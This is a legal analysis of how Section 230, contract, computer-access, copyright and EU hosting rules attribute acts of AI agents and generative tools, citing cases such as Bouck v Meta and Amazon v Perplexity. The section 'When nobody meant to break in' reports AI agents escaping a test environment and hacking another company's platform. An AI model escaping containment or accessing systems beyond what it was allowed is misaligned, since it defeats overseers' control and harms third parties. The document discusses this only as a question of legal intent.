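The rule on notice comes from Zeran v. America Online, a 1997 decision by a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. Before Section 230, a distributor that knew of particular harmful material and did nothing could be liable for it. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, told a Senate committee that Zeran abolished this liability online, so a platform that knew of the material could leave it up. Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sees Zeran as where the courts may have gone beyond what Congress intended.

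Congress also wanted platforms to take an active role in moderating what users post. A New York trial court had held in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy that an online service became liable as a publisher because it moderated users' posts, and Section 230 reversed that result. Under the active-role test, by contrast, editing a user's offer is one of the clearest ways for a platform to lose protection.

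In the Teleflora case, the judge accepted that the allegations might show the company "controls, supervises, monitors, and profits from the offending content". But Teleflora kept its Section 230 protection because it had not created or developed the content. On the same facts, a European host would be at serious risk of losing its protection.

In August 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island even counted a company's passivity against it. The court let a claim proceed against the company behind an anonymous police tip line, accepting the argument that the company was not a publisher because it never reviewed or edited the tips. Goldman considers this clearly wrong, since Section 230 covers a decision to leave material alone as much as a decision to remove it.

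Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects algorithms that recommend content but don't write it. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Second and Ninth Circuits have protected algorithms that suggest users' posts or groups to other users. The Third Circuit took the opposite view in 2024, in a case about a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had shown to a child.

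### Meta's advertising tools

The first cases on generative tools concern fraudulent advertisements. In Forrest v. Meta (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. A California federal court refused to dismiss the case because the parties disagreed about how far Meta's software determined how the finished advertisements looked.

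On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court decided two more cases, with opposite results. The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta had lost money on a Chinese penny stock. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy the shares. At least 86 versions of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist.

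The plaintiffs said the scammers had used three of Meta's tools. Flexible Format selects an advertisement's images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative mixes the advertiser's pictures, text and buttons into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative generates new text and images.

Meta replied that these were neutral tools and that all the offending content came from the scammers. Seeborg disagreed, relying partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced versions that used the phrase, but it also wrote new sentences promising steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without the scammers' inspiration, but considered the language "still the creation of Meta".

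The plaintiffs in Suddeth v. Meta sued over the same type of scheme, but argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed their case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and that Meta's tools were "content neutral", according to extracts quoted in Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the advertisements, as Eslinger (2026) notes in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*.

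The two results are fairly consistent, because composing an advertisement is different from delivering it. Forrest is harder to reconcile with them. Seeborg read that ruling as accepting that a platform could lose protection just by optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more attention, and it is not obvious why improving the layout contributes more to a fraud than finding a better audience. The European Court has treated both kinds of help as possible grounds for losing protection, the first in the eBay case and the second in Coyote System.

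Bouck is also an early ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Nobody has proved that Meta's tools wrote the sentences that deceived these investors.

The same court had earlier held, in Ryan v. X Corp. (December 2024), that X did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts rather than write them, according to Crowell & Moring. This follows from the reasoning in the other cases, because a post that software removes is still the user's, and deciding whether to keep it online is a publisher's job.

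### Knowledge, and why the Bouck plaintiffs still lost

The investors accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud, a claim that in California requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Meta said that its review of advertisements was largely automatic and might miss violations. Seeborg called this "confounding". He wrote that Meta had chosen to have software do the first check and could not then claim to have had no idea what was going on. He thought these advertisements so absurd that a jury could infer Meta's knowledge from their passing the review.

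Four months later the Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about YouTube's partner review. Google could lose its EU safe harbour because of what it knew. In Bouck, the judge had already rejected the Section 230 defence, and knowledge was part of the case for liability.

Goldman criticises Seeborg for deciding when a machine "knows" something without examining the question properly. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that the ruling penalises Meta for having an automated review instead of none. This is a serious objection to the reasoning about the review, but it is weaker against Seeborg's other argument, that Meta might have learned of the fraud when a scammer asked its tool to generate an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat group and enormous returns.

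On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed Bouck on other grounds. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars many class actions that use state law to sue over false statements about securities. Meta argued that the investors had brought themselves within this ban, because if Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the case was about its own false statements, which had led people to buy shares. The argument that had defeated Meta's Section 230 defence therefore also ended the lawsuit. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

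This obstacle is peculiar to investments, and it would not help the operator whose agent lied about a rival's perfume.

### The Grok lawsuits

A court could soon have to consider a system that both makes content and publishes it. In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image tool to all X users. A user could tag Grok's account under somebody else's photograph and ask for a change, and the account would publicly reply with the altered picture. Many people asked Grok to undress women.

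Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026) is a proposed class action filed in California on 23 January. The complaint cites estimates that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% of them probably sexualised women. The plaintiff argues that Grok itself created and distributed the images. She also points to xAI's published instructions to the model, which set no restrictions on adult sexual content unless other instructions did.

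If a user makes such an image elsewhere and uploads it, X has the ordinary defence of a host. When Grok makes the image, X would have to argue that it came from the user who typed the request. That argument is stronger than it would be for the shopkeeper's agent, because "remove her clothes" specifies what makes the picture harmful, while "sell these for the best price" does not mention any rival. But the user supplied only a sentence, and Grok produced and posted the picture. After Bouck, X would struggle to show that xAI, which now owns both services, was not even "in part" responsible for the picture.

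No court appears to have ruled on this. In the California case, requests to move the suit to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings were pending at the end of July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports a dispute over transferring a New York case about nude images to Texas. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) identified another suit, filed in California in March by three teenagers from Tennessee, as a possible test of Section 230. It is unclear whether any of these courts has reached the issue since August.

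### No early appeal

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 10 August 2026, Meta tried to appeal before trial against an order rejecting much of its Section 230 defence. Thousands of plaintiffs, including state attorneys general and school districts, accuse Meta of making Facebook and Instagram addictive for young people.

A defendant can usually appeal only after the final judgment. One exception covers immunity from suit, which would be worthless if the defendant had to go through a trial first. The judges held that Section 230 gives only a defence to liability, which an appeal after trial can adequately protect. They dismissed Meta's appeal without deciding whether the defence was valid.

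Writing for EFF, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will remove users' speech to avoid them. A trial judge can still dismiss a case early, as Seeborg did in Suddeth. But an AI company is more likely to face a factual dispute if its defence depends on how its model produced a sentence, and in the western states it may now have to wait until after a trial to appeal.

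### Is a generated answer somebody else's information?

Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House, has said that it does not protect AI-generated content. Carson argues from the statute's text that a model's output is not the information of "another", because the company selects the training data, tunes the model and sets its parameters, and the model produces the output. He would still protect platforms that host AI-generated material posted by their users.

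One of the two arguments for protection relies on the training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, which opposes protection, expects AI companies to argue that a chatbot "remixes" what other people have written. It replies that this argument fails if the false claim did not exist before the chatbot made it. A Fourth Circuit case, Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, supports that reply. According to Villanueva, Section 230 did not bar claims against a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly produced the errors. The Munich court reasoned similarly about Google's overviews.

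The other argument is that if an algorithm treats every user's input the same way, the output belongs to the user who supplied the input. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer interviewed in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), explains this argument but does not accept it, because the company's own code produces the output.

The prompt argument seems right for a narrow group of cases. If the shopkeeper dictates "his perfume is fake" and the agent puts the accusation into polite German, everything that makes the email defamatory came from her. The argument fails if she only asked the agent to find a buyer and the agent made the accusation on its own. Most real instructions fall between these examples. Bouck suggests that an operator can lose protection even if the user supplied the fraudulent idea and the system only developed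 it.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley concluded that any analysis under Section 230 depends heavily on a system's technical details, and they opposed blanket immunity for AI. They also warned judges to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. For example, if Section 230 protects a system that quotes web pages word for word but not one that summarises them, a company has a reason to prefer quotation, even where a careful summary would mislead fewer people.

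AI companies have not always used Section 230 as a defence. Nolan reports that Character.AI did not raise it in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old user's suicide. A Delaware judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents in a July ruling that let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over its chatbot's false accusations, according to Claims Journal (2026). But a resolution introduced in the California Assembly in June, *Relative to Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996* (California Legislature, 2026), complains that large technology companies have begun to claim in court that Section 230 covers their chatbots' output.

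### Bills in Congress

Carson thinks Section 230's text already excludes generated output, but he wants Congress to say so before the courts extend the section as they did in Zeran. Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would have made the exclusion explicit. Nolan reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

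In his March 2026 testimony, Carson mentioned a newer bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin with the same aim. It is unclear whether he meant their AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI developers and deployers for harm. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed that bill only as introduced. It also lists Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which would instead give AI developers conditional immunity from civil liability.

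Other proposals would repeal Section 230 for everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which ten senators from both parties introduced in December, would repeal it two years after enactment. A House bill, described in Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), would repeal it on 31 December 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn included the two-year repeal in a draft AI law in March 2026, and Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals.

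If Congress excluded only generative AI from Section 230, the agent's operator would lose its defence, but the marketplace that stores the shopkeeper's listing would keep its own. Repealing Section 230 would remove the defence for both.

### A purchase is not publication

All these arguments depend on the claim being about information. But an agent can also buy the wrong goods, delete a folder of invoices or log in to a competitor's account. Someone who sues over such an act is not obviously treating the operator as a publisher or speaker, so the operator may be unable to establish the second element of the defence.

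The closest precedents concern holiday rentals. Santa Monica prohibited platforms from processing bookings for homes not registered with the city. HomeAway and Airbnb argued that this would force them to check and remove their users' listings. In HomeAway v. Santa Monica (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply, because the city regulated bookings and let the platforms display any listing.

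Two 2025 rulings in Goldman's roundup show how much Section 230 protection depends on the wording of the duty. New Orleans required Airbnb to verify a home's registration before any booking, and a federal court there held that this duty concerned Airbnb's conduct "as a booking agent". Goldman is clearly unconvinced, presumably because a platform has little reason to keep a listing it isn't allowed to book. In Nevada, Clark County required platforms to monitor listings and deactivate unlawful ones, and the court accepted Airbnb's Section 230 argument.

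Product-design cases support the same conclusion. Snapchat once had a filter that showed how fast a user was travelling. After three young men died in a high-speed car crash, two of the families sued Snap, saying that users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed. The court held that the duty to design a reasonably safe product has nothing to do with publishing, and that Snap could have met it without monitoring what its users posted.

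Calling something a design defect does not always get a claim past Section 230. The trial judge in the California litigation against Meta found that many of the disputed features concerned Meta's role as a publisher of other people's content, and barred some claims on that basis. A court would probably look at what the agent's operator would have had to do differently. If the agent bought 2,000 empty bottles when the shopkeeper needed 200, the operator could have made it ask for confirmation without having to review or remove anyone's speech.

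It is less clear whether Section 230 covers an agent's purchase from a fraudulent shop, because the agent relied on a web page that somebody else wrote. If the user complains that the agent showed her the page, her claim resembles the recommendation cases that platforms have usually won, but if she complains that it spent her money without asking, her claim is closer to HomeAway.

Some acts consist of words, such as an email that accepts a supplier's offer. An operator could argue that the email is speech protected by Section 230, but it would have to show that somebody else provided the words, and its own system composed them. The defence is therefore likely to fail for most of what an agent does on its own initiative, whether a court treats it as speech or conduct. A supplier who wants payment would still have to establish that the acceptance binds the shopkeeper or the operator.

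## Who acts in law when an AI agent acts?

Suppose the shopkeeper's agent emails a supplier and accepts an offer of 2,000 empty bottles. The software has no legal personality and no money, so the supplier has to show that a person accepted, which lawyers call attribution. That person could be the shopkeeper or the operator.

Attribution has to be settled before any question about a safe harbour. If the acceptance is the operator's own act, a safe harbour does not apply, because it covers only liability for other people's acts. If the acceptance is the shopkeeper's act, the operator may not need a safe harbour, unless some other rule makes it liable for her act.

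The law has no general rule for attributing the actions of software. Contract law, computer-crime law and copyright law each have their own rule, and courts and legislators developed most of these rules for machines that carried out instructions exactly.

### Contracts made by software

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US case law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The Institute thus rejected the comparison with human agents that the word "agent" suggests. Human agents can make contracts for the people they represent.

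Whether the law treats an AI agent like a human assistant or as an instrument matters when something goes wrong. If a shopkeeper tells a human assistant to order 200 bottles and he orders 2,000, the order binds her only if she gave the supplier reason to think he had the authority or if she approves it afterwards. If the law treats an AI agent as an instrument, it has no authority to exceed, so the order is hers, as it would be if she had mistyped the number.

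The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, takes much the same approach. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. This answers the objection that nobody agreed to anything, but it does not identify whom the contract binds. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' official comments describe a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

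In the bottle order, the shopkeeper is the obvious person to treat as the tool's user, because the agent used her name and payment card and the supplier may never have heard of the operator. The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes, such as typing an extra zero into a seller's automated order form that offers no chance to correct it, but this does not help if the individual's own agent added the zero.

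UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, dealt with surprising orders in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected action is still hers. However, the other party cannot rely on the action if both of these conditions hold:

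- the person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

A supplier has no reason to be suspicious of an order for 2,000 bottles from a shop it has never dealt with, so the shopkeeper would have to pay. But if her agent offers €500 each for bottles listed at 50 cents, the supplier should realise something is wrong. It is harder to say what a user of an AI agent could "reasonably have expected". Operators routinely warn that their agents make mistakes, and if a general warning made every mistake foreseeable, the first condition would almost never hold.

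The second condition depends on what the other party knew, which is also hard to establish if that party uses software. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). After a fault on Quoine's trading platform, B2C2's program sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The judges assessed B2C2's knowledge by asking what the programmer knew, because his program could only do what he had written. They found that he had not known of any mistake, and B2C2 won. This approach works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody specifies in advance what a language model will offer a supplier, so a court would learn much less from its developer's state of mind.

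Courts have had less trouble with cases where a company uses software to deal with its customers. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

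These rules determine the legal position between the shopkeeper and the people she deals with. Whether the operator must reimburse her depends on her contract with the operator and on the liability rules for defective or careless services.

### Amazon v Perplexity: whose visit was it?

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided who legally acts when an AI agent visits a website. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how agentic AI fits into federal law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

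Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, but Perplexity went ahead. Perplexity also decided against a user-agent string that would have shown Amazon when a customer was using the Assistant and let Amazon block it, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

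Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A private claimant such as Amazon must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the trial court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, regardless of what customers had permitted.

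The appeal judges lifted the injunction. They began with the way the product works:

1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which again communicates with Amazon.

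Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's. The judges also held that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant. They reasoned that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user accesses Amazon with its help.

Calling the Assistant a tool does little to settle who acted, because companies also act through tools. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a person does the accessing, and the challenge is to work out which person. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the Assistant within password-protected accounts. Perplexity replied that the user had directed everything, and compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the panel did not choose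 between these descriptions. It held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entry. The judges adopted EFF's description of the technology, and EFF interprets the holding to mean that Perplexity did not have the kind of control that would make the access its own.

The reasoning depends heavily on which computer sent the request and much less on who decided what to request, although the user may have said only "buy me toilet paper" and Perplexity's servers supplied the steps. In Coyote System, the Court of Justice treated setting the rules that produced each result as enough for control. The American approach makes more sense for a law about breaking into computers, because entering a place is different from influencing what happens there.

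Two earlier cases had different outcomes. In Facebook v Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA for causing messages to go out on Facebook, but it mainly analysed authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the court assumed there had been access. In Meta v BrandTotal (2022), a trial court found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than that extension, but its provider's servers likewise had no direct contact with the website.

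The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that if Perplexity were liable, its users could face criminal charges for helping it. The ruling does not remove that worry, because it treats the users themselves as the ones accessing Amazon. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against users. They would presumably answer that Amazon lets them into their own accounts. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not decide whether anyone lacked authorisation.

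The claim under California law failed for the same reason, but the reasoning is less convincing here because the state law also covers someone who *causes* a computer to be accessed. More than one person can cause the same event, and it seems plausible that a company whose servers supply each instruction is one of them.

### What the ruling leaves open

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and left open tort claims against Perplexity. It also accepted that a developer with more control over its agent might itself be the one accessing a website.

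The shopkeeper's agent may be a different case because it runs on the operator's servers. When it opens the marketplace's website, the request comes from the operator's computer, not hers. The same is true of ChatGPT Agent. Cooley thinks such direct contact might lead to the opposite result. So two people could type the same instruction into two products, and a court could treat the user as the visitor in one case and the company as the visitor in the other. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. A company could follow that advice without changing how the agent chooses its steps.

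Goldman compares the case with Ticketmaster v RMG, a 2007 dispute over software for buying scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, ticket brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several grounds. Goldman suggests there may be an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which a software provider becomes the one who acts, and he expects inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits over where that line is.

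Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the trial court agrees with Amazon, the panel's account of which computer performed which actions may need re-examining.

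The new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In a footnote, the judges had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon also relied on its terms when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September. A popup told customers that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. But those conditions are a contract with the customer. If the customer is the one visiting the site, she is the obvious person to sue for breaking them, and few retailers want to sue their customers. To hold the agent's operator liable, Amazon would need a further argument, for instance that the operator had accepted the terms itself or induced customers to break them.

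### When nobody meant to break in

A person to whom a court attributes an act may still lack the state of mind that the law requires. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its own models had done something similar. Techdirt explains that prompts in some of Anthropic's tests had told the models that everything around them was simulated, and that a configuration error had left a way out.

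No customer was involved in these tests, so the companies could not attribute the break-ins to a user. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and no human had decided to enter those computers. Techdirt reports a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely, partly for this reason. A claim that does not require intent could turn out differently on the same facts.

### Copyright: who makes the copy?

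US copyright law is stricter, because someone who copies a protected work without permission infringes even if they did not know it was protected. If courts applied this rule literally, every internet provider would be an infringer, because its computers copy whatever passes through them. Judges avoided that result by requiring *volitional conduct*, which means that a person directly infringes only by doing something that causes the copying.

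The rule comes from Religious Technology Center v Netcom (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to an online discussion group, and Netcom, an internet access provider, had computers that copied them automatically. A federal court in California held that Netcom had not made the copies in the legal sense. Some element of "volition or causation" was missing, because somebody else had only used Netcom's system to make them. Netcom could still be liable for contributing to the infringement after the church had complained. Congress drew on this decision three years later when it wrote the copyright safe harbour in section 512.

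Cartoon Network v CSC Holdings (2008) concerned a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision kept on its own premises. A customer chose a programme with the remote control, and Cablevision's machines recorded it for her. The Second Circuit held that the customer made the recording, even though Cablevision owned and maintained the equipment and chose the channels. The court contrasted a request to a human employee, who then operates the copier, with a command to a system that obeys automatically. It also noted that Cablevision had much more control over its video-on-demand service, for which it selected the individual programmes.

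The Supreme Court then split six to three over a similar design in ABC v Aereo (2014). Aereo rented each subscriber an antenna in its warehouse. When she chose a broadcast, the system tuned an antenna, made a copy for her alone and streamed it to her. The case concerned the right of public performance, which is separate from the right to copy. Justice Scalia, in dissent, argued that the subscriber performed the programme because she chose what to watch. The majority held that Aereo performed it too, mainly because its service closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had decided to regulate in 1976. The majority added that a user's choice of content might matter for other kinds of service.

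Lower courts have kept the volition requirement since then. In Perfect 10 v Giganews (2017), the Ninth Circuit explained that "volition" means being the direct cause of the infringement, not an act of will. In VHT v Zillow (2019), the same court said that a website owner could meet the test by selecting the material, instigating the copying, or exercising control beyond the general operation of its site.

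Suppose the shopkeeper tells her agent to add an attractive photograph to the listing, and the agent copies one from a photographer's website. Like the Cablevision customer, she gave a command and a machine obeyed it. But the most important reason for treating that customer as the copier was the customer's choice of a specific programme. That reason does not apply to the shopkeeper, who did not choose this photograph and may not have known that it existed.

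The operator is closer to a video-on-demand service than to the remote recorder, because its system selected the work. The operator would reply that nobody at the company selected anything. That may have been a good answer while courts understood volition as a human decision, but after Giganews the question is causation, and a company can cause a copy through a system it designed to select works.

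As in the GEMA case against OpenAI, who makes the copy probably depends on how much the user's instruction narrows the choice of what to copy. If the user supplies the address of the photograph, she makes the copy. If she asks only for an attractive picture, the operator has a weaker defence than she does, though she may also be responsible because she instigated the copying and publishes the result. If a court found no volition on either side, there would be no direct infringer, which is an unlikely reading of a strict liability law.

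### Statutes about automated acts

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm the claimant alleges. If the rival perfume dealer sued in California over the agent's false email, neither the operator nor the shopkeeper could argue that the software had acted on its own.

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not decide which of them is responsible, and it creates no liability, so the claimant must still prove the case against a particular person under other law. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 would not have stopped Perplexity's argument against Amazon, because Perplexity relied on its users' instructions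 and not on the Assistant's autonomy.

Section 55 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines user-generated content, for which platforms have safety duties. The definition includes content that a user posts with an automated tool, so a listing that the shopkeeper's agent uploads counts as hers. A bot may also count as a user itself if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the platform nor anyone acting for the platform controls it.

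This differs from the DSA, under which only a natural or legal person can be a recipient of the service. Treating a bot as a user prevents a platform from arguing that its duties do not apply because no human wrote the post, but it does not make the bot responsible for anything. The condition about control also means that an agent run by the marketplace itself, unlike an outside agent, cannot be a "user". Its posts might still count as user-generated if a customer applied the tool.

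### Trigger, benefit, configuration and control

| Rule | What mainly decides | Likely result for the shopkeeper's hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law (Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, UNCITRAL Model Law) | Who uses the system to make the contract | The shopkeeper |
| Computer access (*Amazon v Perplexity*) | Whose computer enters the website, and perhaps who controls the agent | Unsettled; possibly the operator |
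| Copyright (volitional conduct) | Who directly causes the copy, especially by selecting the work | Depends on how specific her instruction was |
| AB 316 | Whether the defendant developed, modified or used the AI | No choice between them |
| Online Safety Act, section 55 | Who applied the tool, or whether the platform controls the bot | The shopkeeper, for content she posts through it |

Who triggered the act matters under nearly all these rules, which favours operators, since an agent usually starts with a user's request. But a trigger is good evidence of responsibility only if it largely determines what follows. A user who presses "record" on Cablevision's machine determines which programme it copies, while a user who tells an agent to "sell these for the best price" determines very little about the listing.

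Benefit rarely shows who acted, because usually more than one person gains. The shopkeeper gains from the sale, and the operator gains from her subscription. US copyright law considers financial benefit, together with the right and ability to supervise the infringer, when deciding vicarious liability. But vicarious liability is liability for another person's infringement, so it becomes relevant only after a court has decided who the infringer was.

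Configuration points most clearly to the operator and the developer, and older rules give it the least weight. Cablevision also configured its recorders, but that made no difference because the configuration did not determine which programme a customer would copy. An agent's configuration, however, helps determine which brand and photograph appear in the listing.

The power to stop the act matters most in EU trade mark law, which would govern the brand owner's complaint about the perfume listing. In Daimler v Együd Garage (2016), a Hungarian garage was no longer an authorised Mercedes-Benz repairer, but online advertisements still described it as one. The garage had asked for their removal, and some websites had copied them without its consent. The Court of Justice held that "using" a trade mark requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control of the use, because only someone with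 that control can obey an order to stop. The garage was not responsible for what independent websites did on their own initiative.

The shopkeeper cannot easily argue that she is in the same position as the garage. The agent was working for her, and she can delete the listing from her seller account. The operator can also stop the agent and, unlike her, can prevent the same mistake for its other customers. But the listing advertises her goods, not the operator's, so a court could hold that she alone used the mark even if it found that the operator controlled the choice of brand.

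## Where does the active-role test fit an AI agent, and where does it fail?

In the example so far, the shopkeeper set a goal, and an agent on the operator's servers chose the luxury brand, wrote the listing and posted it. Small changes to these facts affect who chose the brand and who could have prevented that choice.

The table compares five versions of the story. In each one, the marketplace stores the published listing and can claim the hosting exemption for it as long as the marketplace stays neutral. The legal position of the companies behind the agent is harder to determine.

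| Version | Who chose the brand and wording | Who knew the wording beforehand | What the agent's operator stores | Who could have prevented the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper dictates the listing | The shopkeeper | The shopkeeper | Her text | The shopkeeper, or the operator with a filter |
| She sets only the goal | The agent | Nobody | Her goal, stock list and photographs, and the agent's draft | The shopkeeper, the operator and, through training, the developer |
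| The operator steers the agent | The agent, following the operator's instructions | Nobody | The same material | Mainly the operator |
| Another company's agent writes the text | The other company's agent | Nobody | Her goal and the finished text | Both companies, in different ways |
| She runs the model on her own computer | The agent | Nobody | Nothing, because there is no separate operator | The shopkeeper |

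No court appears to have applied the active-role test to an AI agent. The rules on platforms are fairly settled, but extending them to agents relies on inferences, some much safer than others.

### The shopkeeper dictates the listing

Suppose a user types the whole text of a listing, including the brand, attaches a photograph and names the marketplace. The text is clearly information that she provided. If the agent's operator keeps it so that she can reuse it, the operator stores it at her request. If the agent only passes it on, the operator seems to meet the conditions for a mere conduit.

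The view that an agent's operator can claim either exemption is an inference, and a court might instead regard the whole product as an errand service. The operator is probably neutral. Although the model has to process a listing's text to post it, the operator decides nothing based on what the listing says, unlike YouTube in its automated partner review in the AGCOM case.

Few people will dictate every detail of a listing, though. The marketplace's form may ask for a category, a delivery price and the condition of the goods, and the agent will fill in whatever the shopkeeper left out. If the agent ticks "new" for bottles that are testers, she did not provide that information. It is unclear whether a court would treat the agent's tick separately from her sentences. The eBay judgment removed protection for the data relating to a particular offer, which suggests that a court would treat the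 listing as a whole.

The operator also needs the exemption least in this version. The shopkeeper chose the brand and is selling the bottles, so the trade mark owner would struggle to show that the operator used the mark at all.

### She sets only the goal

In the original version, the operator must overcome two independent obstacles to claim the exemption for the listing. The shopkeeper did not provide the brand or the sentence around it, so the listing is probably not information provided by a recipient. Even if a court treated the words as hers, the operator's system drafted the message and selected the keywords, the two activities the Court of Justice singled out in the Google case. Since Coyote System, the operator cannot defend itself by arguing that software did both. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that the operator has no exemption for the listing.

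The active-role test gives a stranger result if the shopkeeper herself lied. Suppose she tells the agent that the bottles are unopened retail stock when they are testers, and the agent turns this into an attractive advertisement. An operator loses its protection for any offer it optimises, apparently even for the seller's own lie. Under Section 230, the operator would have a good argument for keeping its protection, because it added nothing to what made the statement unlawful.

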